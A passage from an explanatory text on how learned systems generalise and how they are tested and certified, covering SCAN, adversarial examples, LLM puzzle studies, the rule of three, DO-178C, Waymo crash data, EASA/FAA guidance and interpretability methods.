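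This explanation does not cover every entry in the table. Altabaa and colleagues' networks failed to learn parity even on their training examples, so they had not learned a shortcut either. Davidovich and Ringel also point out that attention spreads out as inputs grow, which can make a correct method fail. For example, suppose the correct position has an attention score 5 higher than all the others. Softmax then gives it about 148 times the weight of any other single position. Among 32 positions, it gets 83% of the total weight, but among 256, it gets only 37%. The network scores the correct position highest at both lengths, but at the longer one most of the weight goes to other positions. A failure on long inputs is therefore good evidence that the system is unreliable there, but weaker evidence about what it learned.

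### New combinations of familiar words

Someone who learns the verb "to dax" can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) tested whether networks can do the same with SCAN, a small language of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Each command translates into a sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP.

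They trained recurrent networks of many sizes and designs, and divided the commands between training and test in several ways.

| Test commands | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on that command alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on that command alone | 1.2% |

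In the last two rows, the networks had trained on every combination of the other verbs. "Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". Even the successful network made odd mistakes, such as getting "jump right and turn left" wrong although it got "jump right and turn left twice" right. It is hard to imagine a person who understood both commands doing this.

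If Lake and Baroni had used only the random split, they would have reported an almost perfect translator. A network with the same design reached about 93% on unseen commands after training on just 4% of all commands, so it could generalise, but it did not follow the rule "to translate *x* twice, translate *x* and repeat the result".

The "jump" test may be unfair, though. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that nothing in the training data showed that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". When they added eight combinations with "jump" to the training set, the score on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objects that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a follow-up used only familiar words in new arrangements, such as "jump around right", and recurrent networks still failed.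 Convolutional networks did better, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

Lake and Baroni (2023) showed in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that training could fix much of this. They trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small tasks. Each task gave the words different meanings, showed a few examples, and then posed a new combination. To do well, the network had to work out the meanings from the examples each time. On the SCAN "jump" test, its error rate was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same design trained in the usual way.

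On the SCAN length test, however, the error rate was 100%. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when it makes the new task resemble the training tasks, and that it doesn't extend to forms of generalisation absent from training. Swapping the meanings of words is much like relabelling the digits in a Sudoku, and it depends on people knowing that the rules treat all verbs alike, as Sudoku's rules do all digits. The 2023 result is strong evidence against the claim that neural networks can't combine words systematically, but it gives no reason to expect systematic behaviour from a network trained without examples in which word meanings are swapped.

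### Different routes to the same junction

In SCAN, the answer shows whether a network followed the rule, but in other tasks a network can give good answers even though its internal model of the world is incoherent. Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, without a map. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, the transformers predicted the next turn, and nearly all the predicted turns were legal.

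The researchers then compared different routes to the same junction. A driver at a given junction has the same options for reaching Central Park however she got to that junction, so a network that tracks the car's position should accept the same continuations after each route. Parity allows the same test. The inputs 11 and 00 leave `odd` at the same value, so adding the same bits to each must give the same answer.

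The network trained on shortest routes passed this test for only about 10% of the pairs. A network trained on random drives passed it for about 50%, and was much better at telling different junctions apart. The random drives covered more unusual ways of reaching each junction, but there were also many more drives in that training set, so variety may not explain all of the difference.

The researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted the first network's routes. It contained streets that do not exist, some of them crossing over others. As a result, forcing the network off its preferred turn just 1% of the time reduced the proportion of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A hand-written route planner would look up its new position on the map and recalculate the route.

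In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict a planet's next positions very accurately. The simulation used Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet, reasoning that a network that already used the law should need little extra training. It predicted the forces poorly. When a program searched for a formula to fit those predictions, it found one that looked nothing like Newton's law, and it found a different one for each sample of solar systems.

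Predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the forces involved. Kepler described the planets' ellipses accurately decades before Newton explained them. The experiment therefore shows only that the network's method did not carry over to a closely related question, not that its orbits were wrong. This limitation matters for a spacecraft that fires its engine, but it matters very little for predicting next month's position of Mars. The taxi test is more damaging because the inconsistency caused errors in the task the network had trained for.

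### Weather outside the records

Written equations and learned procedures can be compared directly in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs HRES, a model that uses physical equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture move. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are neural networks trained on about four decades of past weather, and they have outperformed HRES on standard measures of average accuracy.

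In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared HRES with the neural networks on days that were hotter, colder or windier than any in the training data for that location. HRES had smaller errors for all three kinds of record at nearly every lead time. The networks underestimated the heat in hot records and the cold in cold ones, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. We would expect this from a procedure that was fitted to the range of its examples and isn't constrained to follow the physics outside that range.

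Scoring forecasts only on days when a record was broken can mislead, because a forecaster who predicted a heatwave every day would score well. But the networks also predicted too few records overall, so false alarms alone don't explain HRES's advantage. The result covers particular networks from the early 2020s, and later ones could do better.

Researchers can remove strong storms from a network's training data to test how well it forecasts them, instead of waiting for a record storm. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues removed all Category 3 to 5 storms from the training data of a network called FourCastNet and then gave it the early stages of Category 5 storms. It forecast storms that were much too weak. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network had some skill at forecasting strong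 storms there, because it could apply what it had learned about them in other basins.

HRES also uses approximations. Clouds are smaller than the boxes it divides the atmosphere into, so people wrote simplified formulas for them and adjusted the constants to fit observations. Those formulas can also fail in unfamiliar weather. But the equations for the movement of air still apply on a record-breaking day.

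### Inputs chosen to cause errors

The tests so far use inputs that someone might meet by chance. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a system fail, often so slightly that a person can't see the change. In the best-known case, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a faint pattern changed each pixel by less than 1% of its range, the network classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

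Random testing misses such inputs because they depend on thousands of small changes that all push the same way. Suppose a linear unit has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +*w* or −*w*. An attacker who can change each input by ε raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, which increases the unit's output by 10,000ε*w*. If the changes go up or down at random, most of them cancel, and the total is typically around √10,000 × ε*w*, or 100ε*w*. The chance that random changes reach even half the attacker's total is at most e<sup>−1250</sup>, which is less than 1 in 10<sup>500</sup>. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though they are not single linear units, behave linearly enough for the same effect to appear.

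The attacker uses gradients to find how to change the pixels, just as training uses them to change the parameters, but raises the loss instead of lowering it. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on small photographs in ten categories. A network with 95.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures scored 3.5% when the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Training on attacked pictures raised that to 45.8%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 87.3%. The 45.8% is only an upper limit on the network's accuracy under attacks of this size, since a better attack might lower it, and ruling that out requires a proof.

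These errors are closely related to shortcuts. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures imperceptibly so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the new training set was full of mislabelled pictures, such as dogs labelled "cat". A second network trained from scratch on this set still classified 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The imperceptible patterns added to the pictures must therefore carry real information about the categories. Using them helps a network score well on held-out pictures, just as recognising the hospital could help the pneumonia network.

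Attacks also work on systems that seem far stronger than human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that played at a superhuman level, mainly by luring it into forming a large group of stones that it failed to recognise was in danger of being encircled and captured. Amateurs could beat the attacking program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo had trained on a vast number of games against itself, but such positions hardly ever came up in them.

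### Puzzles for language models

These tests are harder to design for language models, since few outsiders know what is in the training data. Puzzles that can be made arbitrarily large avoid this problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) used four of them. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 moves and 10 discs need 1,023. A simulator checked every move the models listed.

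The models included versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 that write a long chain of thought before answering. They did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell to about zero by ten discs. The chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew, then got shorter near the point of failure, even though the models had room to write more. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same size.

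*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply by Alex Lawsen that lists an AI model as its first author, soon objected that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models wrote one. The reply also noted that some of the river-crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, have no solution, so the models lost marks for not solving them. Lawsen later said he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained errors, but the point about impossible puzzles is correct.

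The output limit explains less. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 15 discs takes some 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 available, but one for 10 discs takes only about 10,000. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests to address these objections. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the tests included only solvable puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still began to fail at around eight discs, even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time.

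Total failure on long puzzles can come from occasional slips as well as from having the wrong procedure. A model that follows the algorithm but slips on one move in a thousand would complete 8 discs (255 moves) about 77% of the time, 10 discs 36% of the time, and 12 discs (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. The runs with the algorithm supplied are consistent with this explanation, since knowing the method doesn't prevent slips. Occasional slips don't explain why the chains of thought got shorter, or why the models went wrong after only a few moves in small river crossings that have solutions.

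*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) addressed the slips. A hand-written program divided a 20-disc puzzle into single moves, gave a language model the method and the current position for each move, and took a vote among repeated answers. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. People supplied the strategy and the bookkeeping, so the result is evidence of reliable execution, not of planning.

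In a broader comparison, Altabaa and colleagues tested five language models on 27 versions of their tasks, with problem sizes from 8 to 128. They gave the models a description of each task in words and three solved examples. When the models answered directly, with reasoning switched off, they were reliable at the largest size only on tasks that amount to finding one item in a list, such as checking whether a link is present. They failed the majority task on long strings, although the small transformers trained for it had solved it at twice that length.

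With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 (August 2025) solved every task up to size 128, including parity, except addition, bracket matching, and checking whether the bits at three given positions are all 1. The researchers think their format probably caused the bracket failures. As in the earlier experiments, an answer had to list the legal next symbols at every position, which makes 257 lists for 128 pairs, and a single wrong list counted as failure. On addition, between 3% and 25% of the answers ran out of space, depending on how the researchers wrote the numbers. Excluding those answers would raise accuracy considerably at some middle sizes, but the overall result would still be a failure.

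The results are much better than the Apple study might suggest, and they come from a model more than a year old. The general claim that language models can't carry out simple algorithms over many steps is no longer tenable. But someone who saw GPT-5 compute the parity of 128 bits could not have inferred that it would fail to add two 128-bit numbers, which any spreadsheet programmer would consider just as routine.

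### The same tests on written code

Hand-written code fails these tests too. The parity program at the start works on a list of numbers. If someone passes it the text "11010" instead, Python compares the character "1" with the number 1. The two are not equal, so the program never flips `odd` and returns 0, the wrong answer, without an error message. Testing it on a million lists of numbers would not have revealed this.

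Long inputs can also expose faults. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle, and the version in Java's standard library calculated the middle as `(low + high) / 2`. Joshua Bloch, who wrote it, reported in 2006 that this can fail on lists of about a billion items or more, because the sum can exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest value the variable can hold. The fault had been in the library for about nine years.

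The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off in 1996 because it met conditions outside the range its code allowed for. Its engineers had reused guidance software written for Ariane 4. The software stored a value related to sideways speed in a variable that could hold at most 32,767, and Ariane 5 flew a different path that pushed the value past that limit. The main guidance unit and its backup ran the same code, so both shut down.

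Random tests are also very unlikely to catch some faults in hand-written rules. The Pentium division bug came from five missing entries in a table, and Intel estimated that it would affect about one random division in 9 billion. The mathematician Thomas Nicely found it because his work on prime numbers needed a very large number of exact calculations.

With the written code, engineers who had found the fault could at least tell which inputs it affected. From the line that adds `low` and `high`, Bloch could work out that the sum is safe for every list of fewer than about a billion items. No such limit is known for the network that matched brackets up to 256 pairs, so the only way to find out from its behaviour whether it can match 300 is to test it on 300.

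## Showing that failures are rare enough for approval

A system can pass every test in the previous section and still fail too often to fly an aircraft or drive a car. Before approving it, a regulator needs to know how rarely it fails, and a test record with no failures supports only a limited claim about its failure rate.

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

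(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of producing no failures. A network that reads 1,000 X-rays without a mistake could still be wrong about 3 times in 1,000. One failure in *n* trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

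The rule is the counting bound applied to a list with only one candidate, the finished procedure. ln |*H*| is then 0, and with δ = 0.05 the bound gives 3/ε examples. Checking that a finished procedure has at most 1% error takes about 300 examples, while picking one out of 2<sup>1000</sup> programs took almost 70,000.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the situations in which the system will be used, and that the procedure stays the same throughout. Ten thousand video frames from one sunny afternoon count as far fewer than ten thousand independent trials. Searching for adversarial examples also breaks these assumptions, because the searcher chooses the inputs.

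### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators want each kind of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in 10<sup>9</sup> flight hours. This limit comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind, so the limit for each is 10<sup>−6</sup> × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour.

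By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per 10<sup>9</sup> hours on average takes 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would still need about 34 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli, considers ways round this. One is to measure how the time between failures grows as programmers fix faults, then use a statistical model to project that trend forward. But the remaining faults appear ever more rarely, so collecting enough failures to project as far as 10<sup>−9</sup> still takes far too long.

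Another approach is to run two programs from separate teams and rely on them not to fail together. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 coincided with a failure of the other program, the joint rate would be one in 100 million hours, which is ten times too high. Fewer than one failure in 10,000 can coincide, and to show that, the rule of three requires observing 30,000 failures, none of which coincide. At 100,000 hours per failure, this again takes 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours.

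Independent failure is not a safe assumption either. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two networks trained on the same X-rays could likewise both learn the hospital shortcut.

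Butler and Finelli's argument uses only a program's inputs and outputs, so it applies equally to written and learned procedures. It limits how much reliability testing can show, but software can be more reliable than that. Anyone who trusts the parity program for a billion hours is relying on the proof rather than a test record.

### What written software relies on instead

Regulators approve airborne software without measuring how often it fails. The main standard they accept is DO-178C, published in 2011, which covers how developers write and check the software and what records they keep. A safety assessment of the aircraft first assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. For each level, the table shows the usual limit on how often such a failure may happen and how much testing the rule of three would require.

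| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time with 100 copies running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 3 billion | 3,400 years |
| B | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 30 million | 34 years |
| C | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 300,000 | 125 days |
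| D | Slightly more work or some inconvenience | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 3,000 | 30 hours |

The developers write down what the software must do and refine these requirements until a programmer can write code from them. They then link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that the developers must also show by testing that the software meets every requirement and check how it behaves when equipment fails or inputs are invalid.

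The links work in both directions. If a line of code serves no requirement, either somebody forgot to write the requirement or the line should not be there. Reviewers also check the code against the requirements, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do much of this checking.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten yes/no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but as few as 11 tests can meet the level A requirement.

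Coverage is a weak check without the other checks. Testing the parity program on the single string 10 runs every line and both outcomes of its `if`. The faulty version from earlier, with `odd = 1`, also gives the right answer for that string, so the test misses the mistake, but a reviewer could catch it by comparing the line with the requirement to flip `odd` at every 1.

DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software that meets it, so approval at level A does not mean that anyone has demonstrated a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup>. Confidence in the standard comes largely from the good record of airliner software. The standard's steps check code against its requirements, so they can miss a wrong requirement. The MCAS software on Boeing's 737 MAX was designed to push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after that sensor gave false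 readings, and 346 people died.

### Where these steps fail for a network

The code that multiplies a network's inputs by its weights is ordinary software, and developers can take it through every step of DO-178C. But that code doesn't depend on what the network has learned to recognise, so checking it doesn't show that the network recognises runways reliably.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe what goes wrong when engineers apply the steps to a network's weights. Engineers can require a network to find the runway in a camera image, but they cannot refine this into instructions about pixels, so the detailed behaviour comes from the training examples. Tracing fails because nobody can link a particular weight to a particular requirement. Reviewers also cannot check the weights against the requirements, or spot a learned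 shortcut as they might spot an unexplained line of code.

Structural coverage fails because it is too easy to achieve. Every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. Researchers have tried stricter measures, such as the share of units whose output rises above some threshold in at least one test. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2020) found that test sets designed to raise this share exposed fewer faults and contained inputs that were less natural.

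Engineers train a network on powerful computers, then move it to a small computer on the aircraft, often after removing some connections or storing the weights with fewer digits. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that these differences can subtly change the network's behaviour, so the engineers need evidence about the version that will fly.

### Deaths and injuries on the road

Road accidents are common enough for testing to measure some of the relevant rates. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

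Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving than showing that they are as safe. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, because it would have to count about a hundred deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

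Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has driven far more miles than that. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared its crash rates with those of human drivers. They estimated the human rates from police reports and mileage in the same areas, and adjusted them for the streets where Waymo's cars drive most and for injuries not reported to the police. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

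Waymo reports that, over 127 million miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 2 bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26.

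Critics object to the human baseline because it includes drunk drivers and old cars, while Waymo's cars are new and well maintained. Waymo's cars also drive some of their miles with nobody on board, which leaves fewer people to injure. They have driven mostly in mild weather and on city streets, though the baseline accounts for the type of road.

These objections weaken the result but don't overturn it. If careful drivers in new cars have half as many injury crashes as the average driver, a system with 80% fewer than average still has 60% fewer than those careful drivers. When the Swiss Re study compared Waymo only with recent car models, the reduction in injury claims fell slightly, from 92% to 90%. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets.

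Waymo's 127 million miles are too few to settle whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, as Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has repeatedly pointed out. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that the rate was below 2.4 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. Waymo cars had been in at least two fatal crashes, though other road users appear to have caused them. Counting both raises the upper limit to 5 per 100 million miles.

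### Counting again after a change

Waymo also drove those 127 million miles with many versions of its software. The rule of three applies to one fixed procedure, so strictly speaking each version starts with no miles. Adding the versions' miles together is reasonable only if each new version is at least as safe as the last, and the mileage alone can't show that.

Bello, Geißler and colleagues write in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) that once engineers have frozen a network for approval, any change to it reopens the entire process. A change in conditions also calls for new evidence, even if the network stays the same. The pneumonia network's results in New York did not predict its accuracy in Indiana, and a self-driving car's clean record in Phoenix is little evidence that it can drive safely on snow.

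Engineers usually rerun a regression suite, a stored set of earlier test cases, after every change. What passing shows depends on where the cases came from. If they are past failures, passing them shows that those faults have not returned, but it does not give a failure rate. If they are a random sample of real use, 10,000 passes with no failures support a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, provided that nobody used the same cases to train or select the new version.

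Some of the evidence for the old version can be reused by comparing its answers with the new version's. If they differ on at most a fraction *d* of inputs, the new failure rate can't exceed the old rate plus *d*. Suppose the old version had no failures in 3 million trials, so its failure rate is below 1 in a million with 95% confidence. If the two versions then agree on all of 300,000 random inputs, *d* is below 1 in 100,000, also with 95% confidence. The new failure rate is therefore below 1.1 in 100,000 with at least 90% confidence.

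This comparison needs no labels, so it can use any recorded inputs. But the guarantee becomes 11 times weaker, and restoring it fully would take as much testing as the first time. Retraining is also supposed to change some answers, so someone has to check each disagreement. For a car, a different answer also changes what the car encounters next, which a recording cannot show.

A repair may not even fix the fault that prompted it. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 cases that autumn, some after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them.

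Changing one rule in a large rule base also creates a new procedure. In January 1990, a misplaced statement in an update to AT&T's telephone switches disrupted its long-distance network for nine hours. But engineers can often work out which parts of a rule base a change could affect. If they edit one of XCON's 6,200 rules, they can search for every rule that uses its conclusion, then for every rule that uses those rules' conclusions, and so on. If the search ends after 40 rules, the evidence for orders that use none of those 40 still holds. In a tightly connected rule base, the search might reach most of the rules, and the engineers would have to test almost everything again. After retraining a network, they have to assume from the start that they need to do this, because training can change every weight.

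### What aviation authorities now ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept that the old steps are not enough for a trained network. EASA has started with general guidance, mainly a concept paper whose second issue came out in March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning, hand-written symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present.

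Binding rules will take longer. EASA published a proposed amendment on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for code. It has not been published. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European group working on it, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, a year later than the date an earlier version of the page gave. One ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft.

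The FAA has worked from individual projects instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the characteristics that the FAA expects applicants to turn into requirements for each trained model and then show that the model meets. The table shows these characteristics alongside the European documents. Its source for the proposed amendment is Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, which quotes EASA at length.

| | Data | Generalisation | Operating limits |
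|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper | Complete, accurate and correctly labelled, with records of how each data set was made | Tests on independent data, and a numerical bound on how well the model generalises | Defined conditions for the whole system and for its learned part |
| EASA's proposed amendment | Traceable, representative, and independent between training and testing | Checks of performance and robustness, then monitoring in service | A defined operating domain, and no learning during operation |
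| Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | Quality criteria, and separate sets for training, validation and testing | Proof that the model meets its performance requirements and still does so on the aircraft's computer | Only models trained on labelled examples and then frozen, up to level C |
| FAA, project by project | Examples that cover all valid inputs | Expected error, confidence, and sensitivity to small changes in the input | Behaviour both inside and outside the intended conditions |

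The numerical bound on generalisation is the hardest of these to supply. Bounds from learning theory are far too loose, and even a large test set gives a weak one. If a runway detector makes no mistakes on 100,000 independent images, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 3 in 100,000 per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so this bound still allows about one wrong image every hour. The engineers then have to show that the rest of the system can tolerate isolated errors, and that errors do not come in long runs, as they might in fog.

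Much also depends on how well engineers define the operating limits. For a runway detector, these might include camera height, approach angle, visibility and runway type. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask for validation evidence covering normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, objects that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define these limits for the whole system and trace them to the network.

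The authorities also differ on which evidence matters most. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that ED-324 focuses on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished model. Evidence about the process is persuasive for hand-written code because each step produces something a reviewer can check against the requirements. A carefully documented training run can still produce a model that relies on a shortcut, so the FAA has good reason to want measurements of the model itself. But those measurements can't establish the rates of the rarest failures because, as Butler and Finelli showed, the testing would take too long.

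It therefore makes sense to start with less critical functions. EASA will at first exclude learned components at levels A and B, and the joint working group has not agreed on guidance for them. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's position to limited experience and a lack of accepted methods, not to the rule of three. Still, in the earlier table, level C is the highest level for which a company could realistically run enough tests.

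The FAA's first detailed case was at level D. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used a small network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and they agreed on what evidence would meet the existing rules. The case is easy because the pilot makes the decision and the engineers can use the older algorithm to get the right answer for as many test inputs as they want, whereas a runway detector has no such algorithm to check it against.

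One option for more critical functions is to limit what a mistake can do. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA research report published in June on work that ended in 2024, examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the system during flight and hands control to a simpler backup if necessary. The report recommends new standards for AI but sets no requirements for data, generalisation or operating limits. Engineers can write the monitor and the backup by hand and approve them under DO-178C, which reduces how much they need to prove about the network. Run-time assurance works for limits that code can check, such as a minimum height or a maximum bank angle. It helps much less if the network reports a clear runway and the monitor has no other way to check.

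## Reading the procedure inside a trained network

A reviewer who inspects a trained network sees only numbers. If the reviewer could work out from those numbers what the network computes, they could look for a shortcut directly instead of guessing which test input would expose it. Researchers have worked out almost all of what a few small networks compute, and parts of what some large ones compute.

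### Why printing the parameters explains nothing

The variable `odd` in the parity program has a name and stores one thing. The closest equivalent in a network is a feature, a property of the input that the network's internal values represent, such as whether a word is inside quotation marks. Features have no names, and training usually spreads each one over many units, with each unit helping to represent many features.

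Suppose a network has only two units but must record three features, A, B and C. It can represent A by the values (1, 0), B by (−0.5, 0.87) and C by (−0.5, −0.87), which are arrows at equal angles. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two units' values by that feature's own pair and adds the products. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and setting negative results to zero recovers A correctly. But someone who sees only the first unit, with a value of −0.5, can't tell whether B or C is present. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), the same as when none is present.

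This packing, called superposition, works well as long as few features are present at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as one likely reason a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things.

### Stating a hypothesis and testing it

Suppose someone has stripped every name from the parity program, and a programmer suspects that a memory location holds the running parity. If she watches the location and its value always matches the parity so far, that is weak evidence, because the program might write the value there and never use it. She has much stronger evidence if she flips the value halfway through a run and the final answer flips too.

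Interpretability researchers look for components of a network whose values vary with some property of the input, propose what those components compute, and then change them while the network runs. Ablation sets a component to zero or to its average value, which removes any information it carried about the input. Patching replaces its value with the value it takes on a different input. If the explanation is right, ablating the proposed components should destroy the behaviour being explained, and ablating everything else should leave it intact. Researchers also measure how much of the behaviour survives, because an explanation rarely accounts for all of it.

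### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues applied this method to addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After the long delay typical of grokking, the network got nearly all the other pairs right.

According to their explanation, the network turns each number into an angle and adds numbers by adding angles. On an ordinary clock face an hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

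cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

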